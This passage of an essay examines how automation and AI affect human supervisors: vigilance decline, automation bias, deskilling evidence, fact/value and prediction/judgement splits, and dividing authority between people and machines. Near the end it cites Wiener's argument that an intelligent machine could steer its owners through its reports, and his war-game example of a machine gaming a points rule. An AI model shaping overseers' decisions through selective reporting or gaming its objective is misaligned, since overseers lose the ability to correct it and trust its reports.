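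Unlike the ten levels in the 1978 list, this scale has a step for collaboration, in which the user and the agent can both make plans and pass tasks back and forth. It also draws attention to the user's controls. A company that describes its users as collaborators has to give them a way to take over, and anyone can check whether it exists.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the scale to sort a company's agents by risk, with stricter controls at higher levels. The names can cause confusion because "consultant" refers to the user in this scale but to the AI in an earlier one, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents alongside it. An agent whose user is a consultant leads the work, whereas a consultant AI acts only when a person calls on it.

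The objection to a single quantity still applies. An agent could draft emails at level 2 and file them at level 5, and an average of the two would be meaningless. Level 4 also relies on the agent's judgement. By Baum and Laux's test, an approver is a gate, but only for the actions that the agent submits for approval. The user can list some of these in advance, such as logging in to a website. For the rest, the agent has to recognise which actions are important enough to ask about, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this may be difficult.

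Feng and colleagues propose measuring an agent's level by first running it on a set of tasks without help. If it does not succeed often enough, a user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until it does. If the pass mark is 80%, an agent that scores 60% alone, 70% with approvals and 85% with advice would be at level 3. But this procedure partly measures capability, which they wanted to keep separate from autonomy. An agent that never asks for help and fails half its tasks would not qualify for level 5, even if its user can do nothing except watch it or switch it off.

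## Can people who no longer do the work still judge it?

A supervisor can approve an agent's plan, cancel a repair order or read a log, but this is of little use unless the supervisor can tell good work from bad. People mostly learn to do that by doing the work, which the machine now does. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation therefore tends to undermine people's ability to do the job it leaves them. She was writing mainly about chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from aircraft.

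### The job that remains

She starts with designers who regard human operators as unreliable and want to replace them. The designers automate everything they know how to and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, often with little thought about whether anybody can do them. These tasks usually include watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from an automatic system requires skill, and skill fades without practice. Bainbridge cites studies in which operators had to move a plant's output to a new level. Experienced operators did this smoothly, with as few actions as possible, while inexperienced operators made the output swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge thought the experienced operators' sense of how strongly to act, and when, was especially likely to deteriorate. After years of watching a screen, a former expert may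 handle the plant like a beginner. He also takes over when something is already wrong, so he needs more skill than usual. If the plant reacts oddly, he can't easily tell whether it is faulty or he has misjudged his own correction.

Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. An operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Some operators who ran plants by hand came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who has to act as soon as an alarm sounds doesn't have that time.

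Monitoring an automated system is harder than it looks, because the company installed the computer to make decisions better than the operator does. If the computer works faster and uses more information than the operator can follow, he can only check whether its decisions seem acceptable. Feedback can also hide a growing fault. A heater with integral action will hold a room at 20°C while a window seal slowly fails. The resident sees a normal temperature until the heater reaches full power, and then the room gets cold.

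Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her time depended on skills their operators had learned before automation, which the next generation would not have. For Bainbridge, this loss of skill raised the question of whether anyone could deal with an emergency, while Braverman had seen it as a question of power and wages.

### Watching for something rare

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more and more submarines the longer they watched their screens. The psychologist Norman Mackworth imitated their task with a pointer that moved around a blank dial, one step a second. According to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, the pointer skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in a hundred movements, and people had to report each skip. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after half an hour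 and then declined more slowly for the rest of the two hours. Many later experiments found a similar decline. Bainbridge concluded that even highly motivated people can't watch a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it.

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* reports an experiment in which people watched for targets in blocks of just under two minutes. With 16 targets in each block, they were missing about 17% by the end. With only two, they missed 40% at first and 76% by the end, though the last figure is imprecise because it rests on so few targets. A good automatic system fails far less often than once a minute, so the person supervising it has even fewer failures to find than these people had targets.

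A person may miss more signals the longer he watches because the signals become harder to tell from the background, or because he becomes less willing to report anything doubtful. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) shows that psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about which of these explains the decline. He may also stop looking for a while. The cause matters because someone who has become more reluctant to report also raises fewer false alarms, which may be sensible when real signals are rare.

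Something like this seems to happen in breast cancer screening. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed the work of 360 experts who read the mammograms of 1.07 million women in England. Screening found cancer in fewer than one woman in a hundred. The experts' detection rate did not change over 200 cases read without a break, which took most of them more than two hours. But the share of women they called back for more tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, almost entirely because there were fewer false alarms. In a programme that screens two million women a year, that would spare 28,400 women needless tests.

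The experts chose the length of their own sessions, so the result is observational. But two experts read each woman's mammograms, many of them in opposite orders, and the pattern held in both orders. Earlier studies of real work had mixed results. A Norwegian study of mammograms found that experts detected about 5% fewer cancers over their first hundred cases, while a study of 16 radar operators found no decline.

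The English result contradicts the idea that nobody can search for rare things for more than half an hour. It is weaker evidence about supervisors of machines, because the experts made a decision about every woman and worked at their own pace, whereas Bainbridge's operator has nothing to decide until the machine fails.

### Taking over

An operator who notices the failure still has to work out what is going on. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task with varying amounts of help from an expert system, a program that gives advice based on stored knowledge. Then the system failed and people had to decide by themselves. Those who had depended on it most took longer to decide, an effect researchers call the out-of-the-loop performance problem. They had noticed the facts as well as people who worked without the system, but had understood less of what the facts meant.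 Endsley and Kiris attributed this to people receiving answers instead of working them out.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and her colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments. With more automation, people did better at routine work and had a lower workload, but they were less aware of the situation and did worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely once the machine chose actions as well as analysing information. The power-line drone would reach that point if it proposed repairs as well as flagging suspicious pictures.

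Experiments like these can show cause and effect because the experimenter decides how much help each person gets. But Jamieson and Skraaning found little sign of this trade-off among nuclear operators in realistic simulators. Trained operators may know their plant well enough to catch up quickly, while most people in laboratory experiments have had no chance to learn the system that well.

### Following bad advice

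Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no warning, without adequate checking. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with gauges that were always correct. Some students also had a computer aid that usually alerted them to important events. When the aid missed an event, these students responded correctly only 59% of the time, while students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of the same events.

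Thomas Dratsch and his colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The experimenters decided which suggestions would be wrong, so we know the bad advice caused the errors. We are less certain that experience protected radiologists from bad advice, because nobody can assign experience at random, but the results fit Bainbridge's argument that a person needs the skill in order to judge the machine.

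Doctors also follow bad advice from language models. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and his colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. The researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases for half of the doctors, chosen at random. These doctors scored 73% on average and the others 85%, although all 44 had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Neither of these two medical experiments had a group without advice, so they show how much harm wrong advice does, but not whether the doctors would have done better without the AI.

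Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested a stronger form of help. They had 274 people watch an autonomous delivery drone and choose among six actions whenever it ran into a problem. For some people, a simulated AI system blocked actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. The correct action was always among those left in the nine rounds used to measure accuracy. Accuracy improved only when a single action remained, and by then the system had in effect made the decision. Cutting the choice from six actions to two made no significant difference.

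### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

Automation bias affects people who have the machine's help. Bainbridge also predicted that they would do worse without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 very experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The centres introduced an AI system at the end of 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The study mainly compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 examinations done without AI in the three months after.

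*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one adenoma in Poland, and at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in Norway.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, while using it on other days | After AI was removed |
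|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | not studied |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | not studied | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | not studied | 36.3% |

The Polish doctors found adenomas in 6 fewer patients out of every 100 when the AI was off than they had before it was introduced. With a sample of this size, the true drop could be from about 2 to 10. They did not find fewer advanced adenomas per examination.

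A before-and-after comparison cannot show that the AI caused the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which gave the centres room for other patients. The number of examinations almost doubled, so the doctors may have been more rushed or seen different kinds of patients. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and several other differences. But Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that they did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what doctors find.

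Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group after the AI was removed. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp could have fallen by up to 24% or risen by up to 12%. The Polish estimate, a 31% fall in the odds, is outside that range, but it is uncertain enough that the two results are compatible. The Norwegian study wasn't randomised either, and some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase.

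The two studies also addressed different questions. The Polish doctors were using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that unaided detection may drop while doctors are used to having help and recover afterwards. If so, the doctors had got out of the habit of looking carefully rather than lost a skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was marking polyps, and another in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

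There is little evidence about doctors so far. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI.

### Programmers who skip the mistakes

Someone who starts out with AI may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this at the AI company Anthropic in a randomised trial with 52 programmers. All knew the programming language Python, but none had used Trio, a library for making a program do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, and half could use an AI assistant that was able to write both. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

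The programmers with AI scored about 4 points lower on the 27-point quiz. They weren't significantly faster on average, though all of them finished both programs, while four of the 26 people without AI did not. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill that a supervisor of AI-written code needs most. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them alone.

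How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Four programmers had it write everything and scored 39% on the quiz. Seven asked it only about concepts, finished nearly as fast, and scored 65%. Two had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and scored 86%. These groups are tiny and the programmers chose their own methods, so the more curious ones may have scored higher anyway. Only the comparison between people with and without AI was randomized.

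The trial measured what people learned in about half an hour, with a quiz straight afterwards, so it doesn't show whether the gap would persist through months of work with the library. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and people had to type questions to it. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with agents, since part of the learning may have come from thinking about what to ask. Fan (2026) argues in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that nobody can currently tell whether AI is eroding skills across the workforce, because records of AI use show what people produce but not what they could do alone.

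### When automation is still worth it

None of this means that people should go back to working by hand. According to Zhou, a review of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients found that doctors detected adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that AI cut the rate of missed adenomas by 55% in a similar set of 28 trials.

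Budzyń and colleagues suspect that such trials exaggerate the benefit of AI, because doctors who are used to it may do worse than usual in the examinations without it. In their own data, a comparison limited to the period after AI arrived would show detection rising from 22.4% without AI to 25.3% with it, but would miss the earlier rate of 28.4%. Zhou thinks this suspicion is hard to support without checking how each trial was designed. At Zhou's own hospital, a trial period with AI made no significant difference.

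In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. This suggests that a supervisor's own skill largely determines whether supervision adds anything. It also means that if the machine improves enough, a supervisor can stop being useful without losing any skill.

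Automation can also free people to think. Bainbridge cites a study in which pilots reported planning further ahead in aircraft emergencies when the autopilot was flying. In bad weather they reported planning less, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with it.

Losing a skill does no harm if nobody needs it to catch the machine's mistakes. Hardly anyone today can calculate a logarithm by hand, but there are other ways to find an error. Prony's workshop already did so by doing every calculation twice. If stopping a plant is simple and cheap, an automatic shutdown can replace the skill of steadying it by hand.

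Automating a task may be worthwhile even if supervisors lose a skill that matters. Suppose a person working by hand gets 500 of 10,000 cases wrong, while a machine gets 100 wrong. A supervisor in good practice catches half of the machine's errors and leaves 50, while one who is out of practice catches a tenth and leaves 90. Losing the skill adds 40 errors, but there are still 410 fewer than with manual work. Working by hand would be better only if an average machine error did more than about five and a half times as much harm as a human one (500 divided by 90). That is possible, because a machine can repeat the same mistake thousands of times before anyone notices, as Knight Capital's router did.

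### Keeping supervisors able to judge

The simplest remedy for failing attention is rest. In Mackworth's experiment, a half-hour break restored performance completely. Klein and Feltmate describe a later experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Telling people what they had missed also helped, but urging them to be especially attentive did not. But breaks do not always improve performance. After a break, the English mammogram readers went back to calling in more healthy women, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting them work for as long as they like.

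Displays can show operators how far to trust the machine in each case. In 2006 John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested this with 30 flight instructors in a simulator, using a computer aid that gave advice on handling ice on the aircraft. Half of the instructors knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The others saw its confidence in each judgement. They stalled less often and were more likely to try another response when their first didn't work. Such a display helps only if the machine's confidence is lower when it is wrong. Bainbridge also says that operators won't watch a display if the machine hardly ever fails, and that they may learn less about a plant from a display that requires no thought.

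Another remedy is to hand part of the task back to people for a while. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy (1996) had people fly a simulator while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. People were bad at noticing the system's failures. Some of them then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes. After the system took over again, they detected significantly more of its failures than people who had never done the task themselves. Ten minutes is too short to rebuild a lost skill, so the manual work probably restored their attention or their understanding of the gauges.

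Supervisors can also practise on planted errors. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect more signals when signals are frequent, and that people who train with frequent signals still do better when signals become rare. Airports routinely add fake weapons to the X-ray images that staff check. This practice may not be enough, since staff in one undercover test missed more than 70% of the mock weapons and explosives.

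Planted errors can also measure how well the supervisor catches mistakes. The company with the power-line drone could put 20 pictures of known cracks among those its software had passed as sound, and count how many the engineer finds. If she finds 12, her true detection rate could still be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, so the company would have to repeat the test. The test would also overstate her detection rate if planted cracks were much more common than real ones. Bainbridge warns against faking failures of the computer itself, because operators would stop trusting it. The company might avoid this loss of trust by telling the engineer about the test and showing her afterwards which pictures were planted.

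To maintain operators' skill, Bainbridge recommends a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator where that is impractical. A crude simulator is enough for learning how a plant behaves, but learning to react quickly requires an accurate one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wants operators to practise solving problems in general as well as following procedures. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper by a European medical society, similarly recommends that doctors regularly practise with the AI off.

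The Polish study gives a reason not to expect too much from practising without AI. After the AI arrived, the endoscopists still did 648 of 1,382 examinations without it, which is far more practice than most such schemes would provide. Their detection rate in those examinations was still lower than before. If the AI caused the drop, working without AI nearly half the time was not enough to prevent it. Deliberate practice, in which somebody tells the doctors what they missed, might do better than switching the AI off.

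Practice at diagnosing faults costs the most in plants that almost never fail, because the company has to pay for a simulator, an instructor and the operators' time. Operators in a plant with alarms throughout the day get this practice as part of their normal work.

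## Can judgement be kept apart from execution at all?

Endoscopists, programmers and plant operators all seem to learn to judge work partly by doing it. This casts doubt on the division between judgement and execution, because the two may be parts of one activity that only look separate on an organisation chart. Philosophers and social scientists have argued about this since at least the 1940s. Most of them were thinking of some people judging and other people executing, but their arguments also apply to machines.

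### Facts and values

In *Administrative Behavior*, first published in 1947, the American political scientist and later AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1997) calls the facts and values that go into a decision its premises. A factual premise is about how the world is, and a value premise is about how it ought to be. Simonsen (1994), in *Herbert A. Simon*, quotes Simon's example of a park foreman choosing between cutting grass, planting and mending roads. The foreman's value premises are the standards of appearance, cleanliness and recreation that the law and the public expect. His factual premises are budgets, work methods and costs.

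The argument for keeping judgement and execution apart is that facts do not logically determine goals. No amount of information about the cost of mowing shows how tidy a park should be. Simon wrote, in a passage quoted in Spender's *Simon and Knight* (2024), that reason goes to work only after somebody has supplied it with "should's" as well as "is's". If so, a town council can supply the values, and a foreman or a machine can find the facts and work out what to do. Even a perfect calculator would still need to be given a goal, so greater intelligence does not remove the need for someone to supply the values.

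Simon also had a practical argument. If a fire chief could decide that parks matter more than fire engines and turn his department into a recreation department, responsibility would disappear. The chief may be perfectly able to compare the two, but he isn't entitled to settle the question.

Simon knew that facts and values are not "neatly sorted" in real problems. A police department, for example, treats catching criminals partly as an end in itself and partly as a means of protecting citizens. People can also set values without thinking about them. If a recreation department wants to improve children's health, fill their leisure time and prevent delinquency, and its programme consists mainly of athletics for teenage boys, the programme gives each aim a certain weight in practice, even if the administrator never considered the weights. A machine that drew up the programme would set these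 weights in the same way.

Critics think the line between facts and values is itself unsound. *Administrative Behavior* translates "Alternative A is good" into two statements, that A will lead to maximum profit and that maximising profit is good. Simon held that only the first belongs to science and that the second rests on human fiat. *Some effects of the binary view* (2022) objects that this allows people to ask why A is good but not why profit is good. An answer to the second question would probably contain more facts, for instance about what happens to the workers of unprofitable companies. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* (2004), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argues that many words, such as "cruel", describe and evaluate at once. People who run a website state a value when they tell a program to remove cruel comments, but the program still has to evaluate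 each comment to carry out the instruction.

These objections leave Simon's logical gap intact but make it less useful for dividing up work, because facts bear on every aim except the most final one, and hardly any real instruction states that one. *Science and Values of Administration* (1960) concludes more modestly that an applied science can be neutral only in making goals explicit and agreeing on their weights. On this view, people create the separation when they write the goals down, rather than finding it in the problem, and its quality depends on what they wrote.

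### A 30% chance of rain

Three economists have drawn a similar line for AI. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, split a decision into prediction, which estimates how likely each state of the world is, and judgement, which works out how good or bad each action would be in each state. This is a narrow meaning of "judgement", but it allows an exact statement of how the two parts fit together:

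value of an action = sum over all states of (probability of the state × payoff of the action in that state)

Prediction supplies the probabilities and judgement supplies the payoffs. The best action is the one with the highest value.

*Prediction Machines* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) illustrates this with rain and umbrellas. Suppose Maya is going to a job interview and Tom is going to the gym, and both hear that there is a 30% chance of rain (an invented figure).

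| | Nuisance of carrying an umbrella | Cost of getting wet if it rains | Expected cost of going without (30%) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | £1 | £10 | £3.00 | Takes the umbrella |
| Tom | £1 | £2 | £0.60 | Leaves it at home |

Maya should take the umbrella if the chance of rain is above 10%, and Tom if it is above 50%. Neither needs to know meteorology, and the forecaster doesn't need to know about the interview. If the forecaster announced "take an umbrella" instead of "30%", the advice would be wrong for Tom.

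The same split lets a bank automate its decisions about credit cards. Agrawal and colleagues point out that a bank needs little judgement if it knows whether a purchase is fraudulent. If it is unsure, it also has to know how bad it is to refuse an honest customer and how bad it is to let a thief through. Suppose the first mistake costs £5 and the second £200. With p for the chance of fraud, the bank should refuse the purchase if

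200 × p > 5 × (1 − p)

p > 5/205, or about 2.4%

Somebody at the bank makes this judgement once, and a machine can then apply it to millions of purchases.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that better prediction makes judgement more valuable, because a forecast is of little use to someone who can't say how much they mind getting wet. The umbrella example shows a limit to this. If forecasts were always right, Maya and Tom would both take an umbrella on wet days and leave it at home on dry ones, because they both dislike getting wet more than carrying an umbrella, and how much more wouldn't affect their choice.

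The split also depends on earlier decisions. The forecaster had to decide what counts as rain. If the 30% is mostly drizzle, which Maya's coat can keep out, she needs separate forecasts for drizzle and downpours, and only somebody who knows what she cares about would think to divide the weather there. The formula also starts from a fixed list of actions, which might leave out a better one, such as taking the bus. Choosing the states and actions means deciding which differences matter, a problem that Ashby's law also left open.

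### Finding out what one wants

Simon and the economists assume that somebody can state the values before the work begins. In *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, the political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959) imagined an administrator who tries to do this for a policy on inflation. The administrator ranks goals such as full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings by importance, then rates every possible policy by how far it would achieve them all. Lindblom thought that real administrators instead compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one. Choosing the goals and analysing the action needed are then "closely intertwined", as the University of Utah's *"Muddling Through"?* summarises it. A minister may discover how much unemployment she would accept for lower inflation only when she compares two actual budgets.

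Simon came to accept something like this about design. He gave the example of a painter in oils who puts a patch of colour on the canvas, sees a pattern she had not intended, and gets a new idea of what the picture should be. Chua (2015), in *Design Without Final Goals*, interprets Simon's theory as one in which designers welcome such unintended results and adopt them as new aims. The engineer who flew her drone by hand was in a similar position when she noticed the tree near the power line, because seeing it gave her a reason to look for others.

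The anthropologist Lucy Suchman challenged the separation on different grounds in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). She opens by comparing a European navigator, who plots a course and tries to stay on it, with a navigator from Truk, in the western Pacific, who sets out with only a destination and responds to the wind, waves and stars as he meets them. The Trukese navigator can point towards the island at any moment, but he can't describe his course. Suchman argues that everybody acts like him, including people who have a plan. In her view, a plan is a resource for action but does not determine it. A canoeist about to run some rapids may plan to keep left, pass between two rocks and then pull hard to the right. Once in the water, the canoeist drops the details and relies on skill. The plan was still useful because it put the canoe in a good position from which to use that skill.

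Her main evidence comes from films she made at Xerox's research centre in California of pairs of people using a photocopier. Its computerised help system displayed instructions according to its designers' plan of the job. The machine could detect only a few of the users' actions, such as pressing buttons and opening covers. If users misunderstood an instruction but happened to produce the expected signal, the machine moved on to the next step without detecting the misunderstanding.

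In a 1993 paper, Simon and Alonso Vera replied that a program can also respond to its surroundings at every step, so the need to respond does not set people apart from computers. That seems correct, but it doesn't justify Taylor's instruction card. Suchman's argument is strong against anybody who, like Taylor, expects a planning office to settle the details of the work beforehand. It is weaker against a captain who sets a destination, because a canoeist who abandons the plan still wants to reach the bottom of the rapids upright.

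The painter and the minister are harder cases for separating judgement from execution, because their aims change as well as their methods. Some judgement therefore has to come after execution begins, but it doesn't follow that whoever does the work must also decide whether to adopt a new aim. The engineer could report the tree and let the power company decide whether it wants a survey of trees.

### The slave who knows better

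That solution relies on someone who sees more than the order mentions and still defers to the person who gave it. In 1960 Wiener doubted that anyone could count on this. He argued that slavery is self-contradictory as well as cruel. The owner wants a slave who is both intelligent enough to help and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Wiener thought clever Greek philosophers must often have dominated the less intelligent Romans who owned them. He expected the same trouble from machines as they became more capable.

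Suppose the slave can see that an order rests on a mistake. If he carries it out, his intelligence has done the owner no good, but if he does what the owner ought to have ordered, he is not obeying. He can avoid this dilemma by pointing out the mistake and waiting for an answer, which amounts to giving the owner feedback. But an owner who depends on such reports will see the situation largely as the slave describes it, so the slave can steer the owner's decisions without disobeying any orders.

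Wiener gave no case of a slave who did this, and his argument is about complete subservience. Partial subservience is common. According to Simon, employees follow a superior's decisions without examining the merits, but only within what he calls a zone of acceptance, and outside it they disobey. A good civil servant is intelligent and still carries out policies she argued against. Wiener's argument does rule out a machine that always obeys and also protects its owners from their own bad orders.

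Wiener also denied that there is a fixed level at which machine work ends and human judgement begins. He used games to describe several levels of decision. A chess player first needs tactics for the moves in front of him. Above tactics is strategy, the policy by which he picks his moves. At the next level, he assesses that strategy, using the record of many games to judge what considerations should have gone into it. He can also ask how much of that record is still relevant, since old games matter less as chess theory develops. Each level requires the study of a much longer past than the one below.

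The simplest game-playing machines were on the lowest level, because they gave a fixed weight to each feature of the position. The checkers programs that learned from past games had begun to improve their own policy. Wiener saw no foreseeable limit to how high a level machines could reach. He thought that for a long time the brain would still do better at some level, but that this level might keep moving up. So far it has moved up, and AI systems now do part of the research on how AI systems should learn, which in Wiener's terms is the assessment of strategy.

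Decisions have no highest level at which people could be sure of staying in control. Wiener compared the levels to Bertrand Russell's hierarchy of classes, classes of classes and so on, and thought it futile to look for a policy that is best at all of them. People who want to keep the decisions above a certain level have to choose that level themselves.

### Is judgement peculiar to people?

Some critics of AI think machines have no judgement at all. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a program in the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. He was dismayed that some psychiatrists saw it as the beginning of automatic therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished judgement from calculation. He argued that a person's judgement comes from having a body, growing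 up among other people and being treated as a human being, and that a computer has none of this.

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith drew a related distinction between judgement and reckoning, his term for what computers do. For Smith, judgement is deliberate thought that rests on ethical commitment and responsible action and suits the situation. Someone who judges knows that their picture of the world may be wrong, and cares whether it is. Smith left open the possibility that machines could do this, but he saw no sign of it in the AI of his time. He also worried that people impressed by reckoning would come to expect nothing more from one another.

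Others see only a difference of degree. Weizenbaum reports that John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, once asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answered "nothing". Simon wrote in 1997 that computers were capable of thinking, solving problems "and, yes, making decisions", such as evaluating credit risks. He regarded an expert's intuition as the recognition of familiar patterns, which there is no obvious reason to think only people can do. Agrawal and colleagues mention the engineer Jeff Hawkins, who holds that human intelligence is essentially prediction, though many psychologists and neuroscientists disagree. If Hawkins is right, judgement is also a form of prediction, and the economists' distinction between the two separates different uses of the same ability.

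We can sort these claims by asking whether each objection would still stand if a machine did the task as well as the best person. Claims about ability would not, and quite a few have already failed. Weizenbaum found it hard to see how a program could understand the question "Will you come to dinner with me this evening?" as a shy young man's longing for love, although he said this did not prove it impossible. Language models explain such things easily. Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc*, thought that the computers of his day could hardly handle vague ideas and would have to reject the material of poems and novels as formless. He also thought that machine translation could at best be a system with an expert human critic. Today's models write poems and novels on request and translate many everyday texts without a critic. Smith described machine learning as good at short inferences from a great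 many weak clues, in contrast to long chains of reasoning. AI systems now produce mathematical proofs with very long chains of reasoning, including some for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

The economists' assumption that only people can judge has also weakened. Agrawal and colleagues made it because, beyond rudimentary experiments, no AI could work out what outcomes are worth to a person. But if Tom takes his umbrella when the chance of rain is 60% and leaves it when the chance is 40%, a program can infer that getting wet costs him between £1.67 and £2.50. A language model told about the interview can infer that Maya would probably hate to arrive soaked. Such inferences are sometimes wrong, but people also sometimes misjudge what they will mind.

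Other claims do not depend on how well the machine performs. They may be mistaken, but no performance test could show that. Weizenbaum accepted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, but said they ought not to be given these tasks, because people in court or in therapy are owed respect and understanding from another person. Wiener argued that whoever transfers a choice between good and evil to a machine remains fully responsible for that choice.

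Standing is independent of ability in the same way. A law student may propose a better sentence than the judge, with better reasons, but the prisoner will still serve the sentence the judge gives. The judge's decision counts because a legal system has given her that office and can take it away. The same system could give the office to a machine, so standing is not a permanent barrier to automation. But a parliament would have to grant the machine that standing, because it could not acquire it by getting better at law.

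Smith's demand for commitment is the hardest to assess because only part of it concerns behaviour. An AI agent that runs its own code, finds that the result contradicts its prediction and corrects itself is treating the world as the authority, which is some of what Smith asked for. But he also required that the result matter to whoever is judging. There is no agreed test for that, so better performance alone does not settle the dispute.

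### Dividing authority instead of ability

The lasting way to separate judgement from execution is to divide them by authority. A division by ability, which gives judgement to people because machines can't do it, has to be redone every time machines improve. A division by authority specifies which questions a machine may settle and which it may only advise on, regardless of who is better at answering them. The machine can forecast the rain, estimate what Maya would pay to stay dry, and suggest the bus, but Maya still decides whether to go out.

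This arrangement already exists in medicine. Suppose a scan shows a mass in a patient's liver, and a program puts the chance that it is malignant at one in three. Agrawal and colleagues use similar figures, and ask whether the radiologist or someone later in the process is the best person to weigh the payoffs of a biopsy. The patient knows less medicine than the radiologist or the program, but can still refuse the biopsy. We give patients this right partly because the needle goes into their bodies, and partly because they know things about their own lives that the doctor does not. If a program knew enough about a patient's life, the second reason would disappear, but the first would remain.

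If the machine is better at weighing benefits and harms, this division will lead some patients to refuse a biopsy that would have saved them. Someone who cares only about results could fairly ask why people should still make the final decision. An answer has to appeal either to something other than results, such as the right to run one's own life, or to the risk of being wrong about the machine. Wiener simply thought that any sensible person would put human purposes first in dealings between people and machines.

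People can also divide authority without foreseeing the whole job. Wiener contrasted a machine whose designers must foresee every step with what he called "tentative foresight", in which people look ahead to a certain point and continue from there as new difficulties arise. His translation system could work this way, with the machine offering several versions of each sentence and the human critic choosing among them as the work went on, instead of judging a finished text. Translators may no longer need this arrangement for most texts, but it suits any task in which people find out what they want along the way.

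But the critic can choose only from the versions on offer, so the Greek philosopher still has influence. Simon's definition of authority makes this influence easier to detect. He says people accept authority whenever they let another person's decision guide them without examining its merits, so a superior can accept a subordinate's authority as well as the reverse. His example is an executive who asks his secretary to decide about some filing cabinets and accepts her recommendation without looking into it, which puts him under her authority on that matter.

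## Can human feedback give a machine the right purpose?

People who keep the authority to set a machine's purpose still have to get that purpose into the machine. Wiener used "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs, to explain why this is hard. A father acquires a paw that grants three wishes, and he asks for £200. Soon a man from the factory where his son works arrives to say that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is offering the family £200. The parents wish for their son back, and when his ghost knocks at the door, they use the last wish to send it away.

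In *God and Golem, Inc*, Wiener predicted that learning machines would be as literal-minded as the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's story, which grants what people ask for even if they should have asked for something else. He believed that the United States and Russia might be considering letting such machines decide when to launch their nuclear weapons. No machine could learn this from real nuclear wars, because they would probably wipe out humanity first. It would have to practise on war games, in which people have decided what counts as winning. If the rules give points for destroying enemy bases and none for the survival of one's own country, the machine may choose a strategy that wins the game but would get the country destroyed in a real war.

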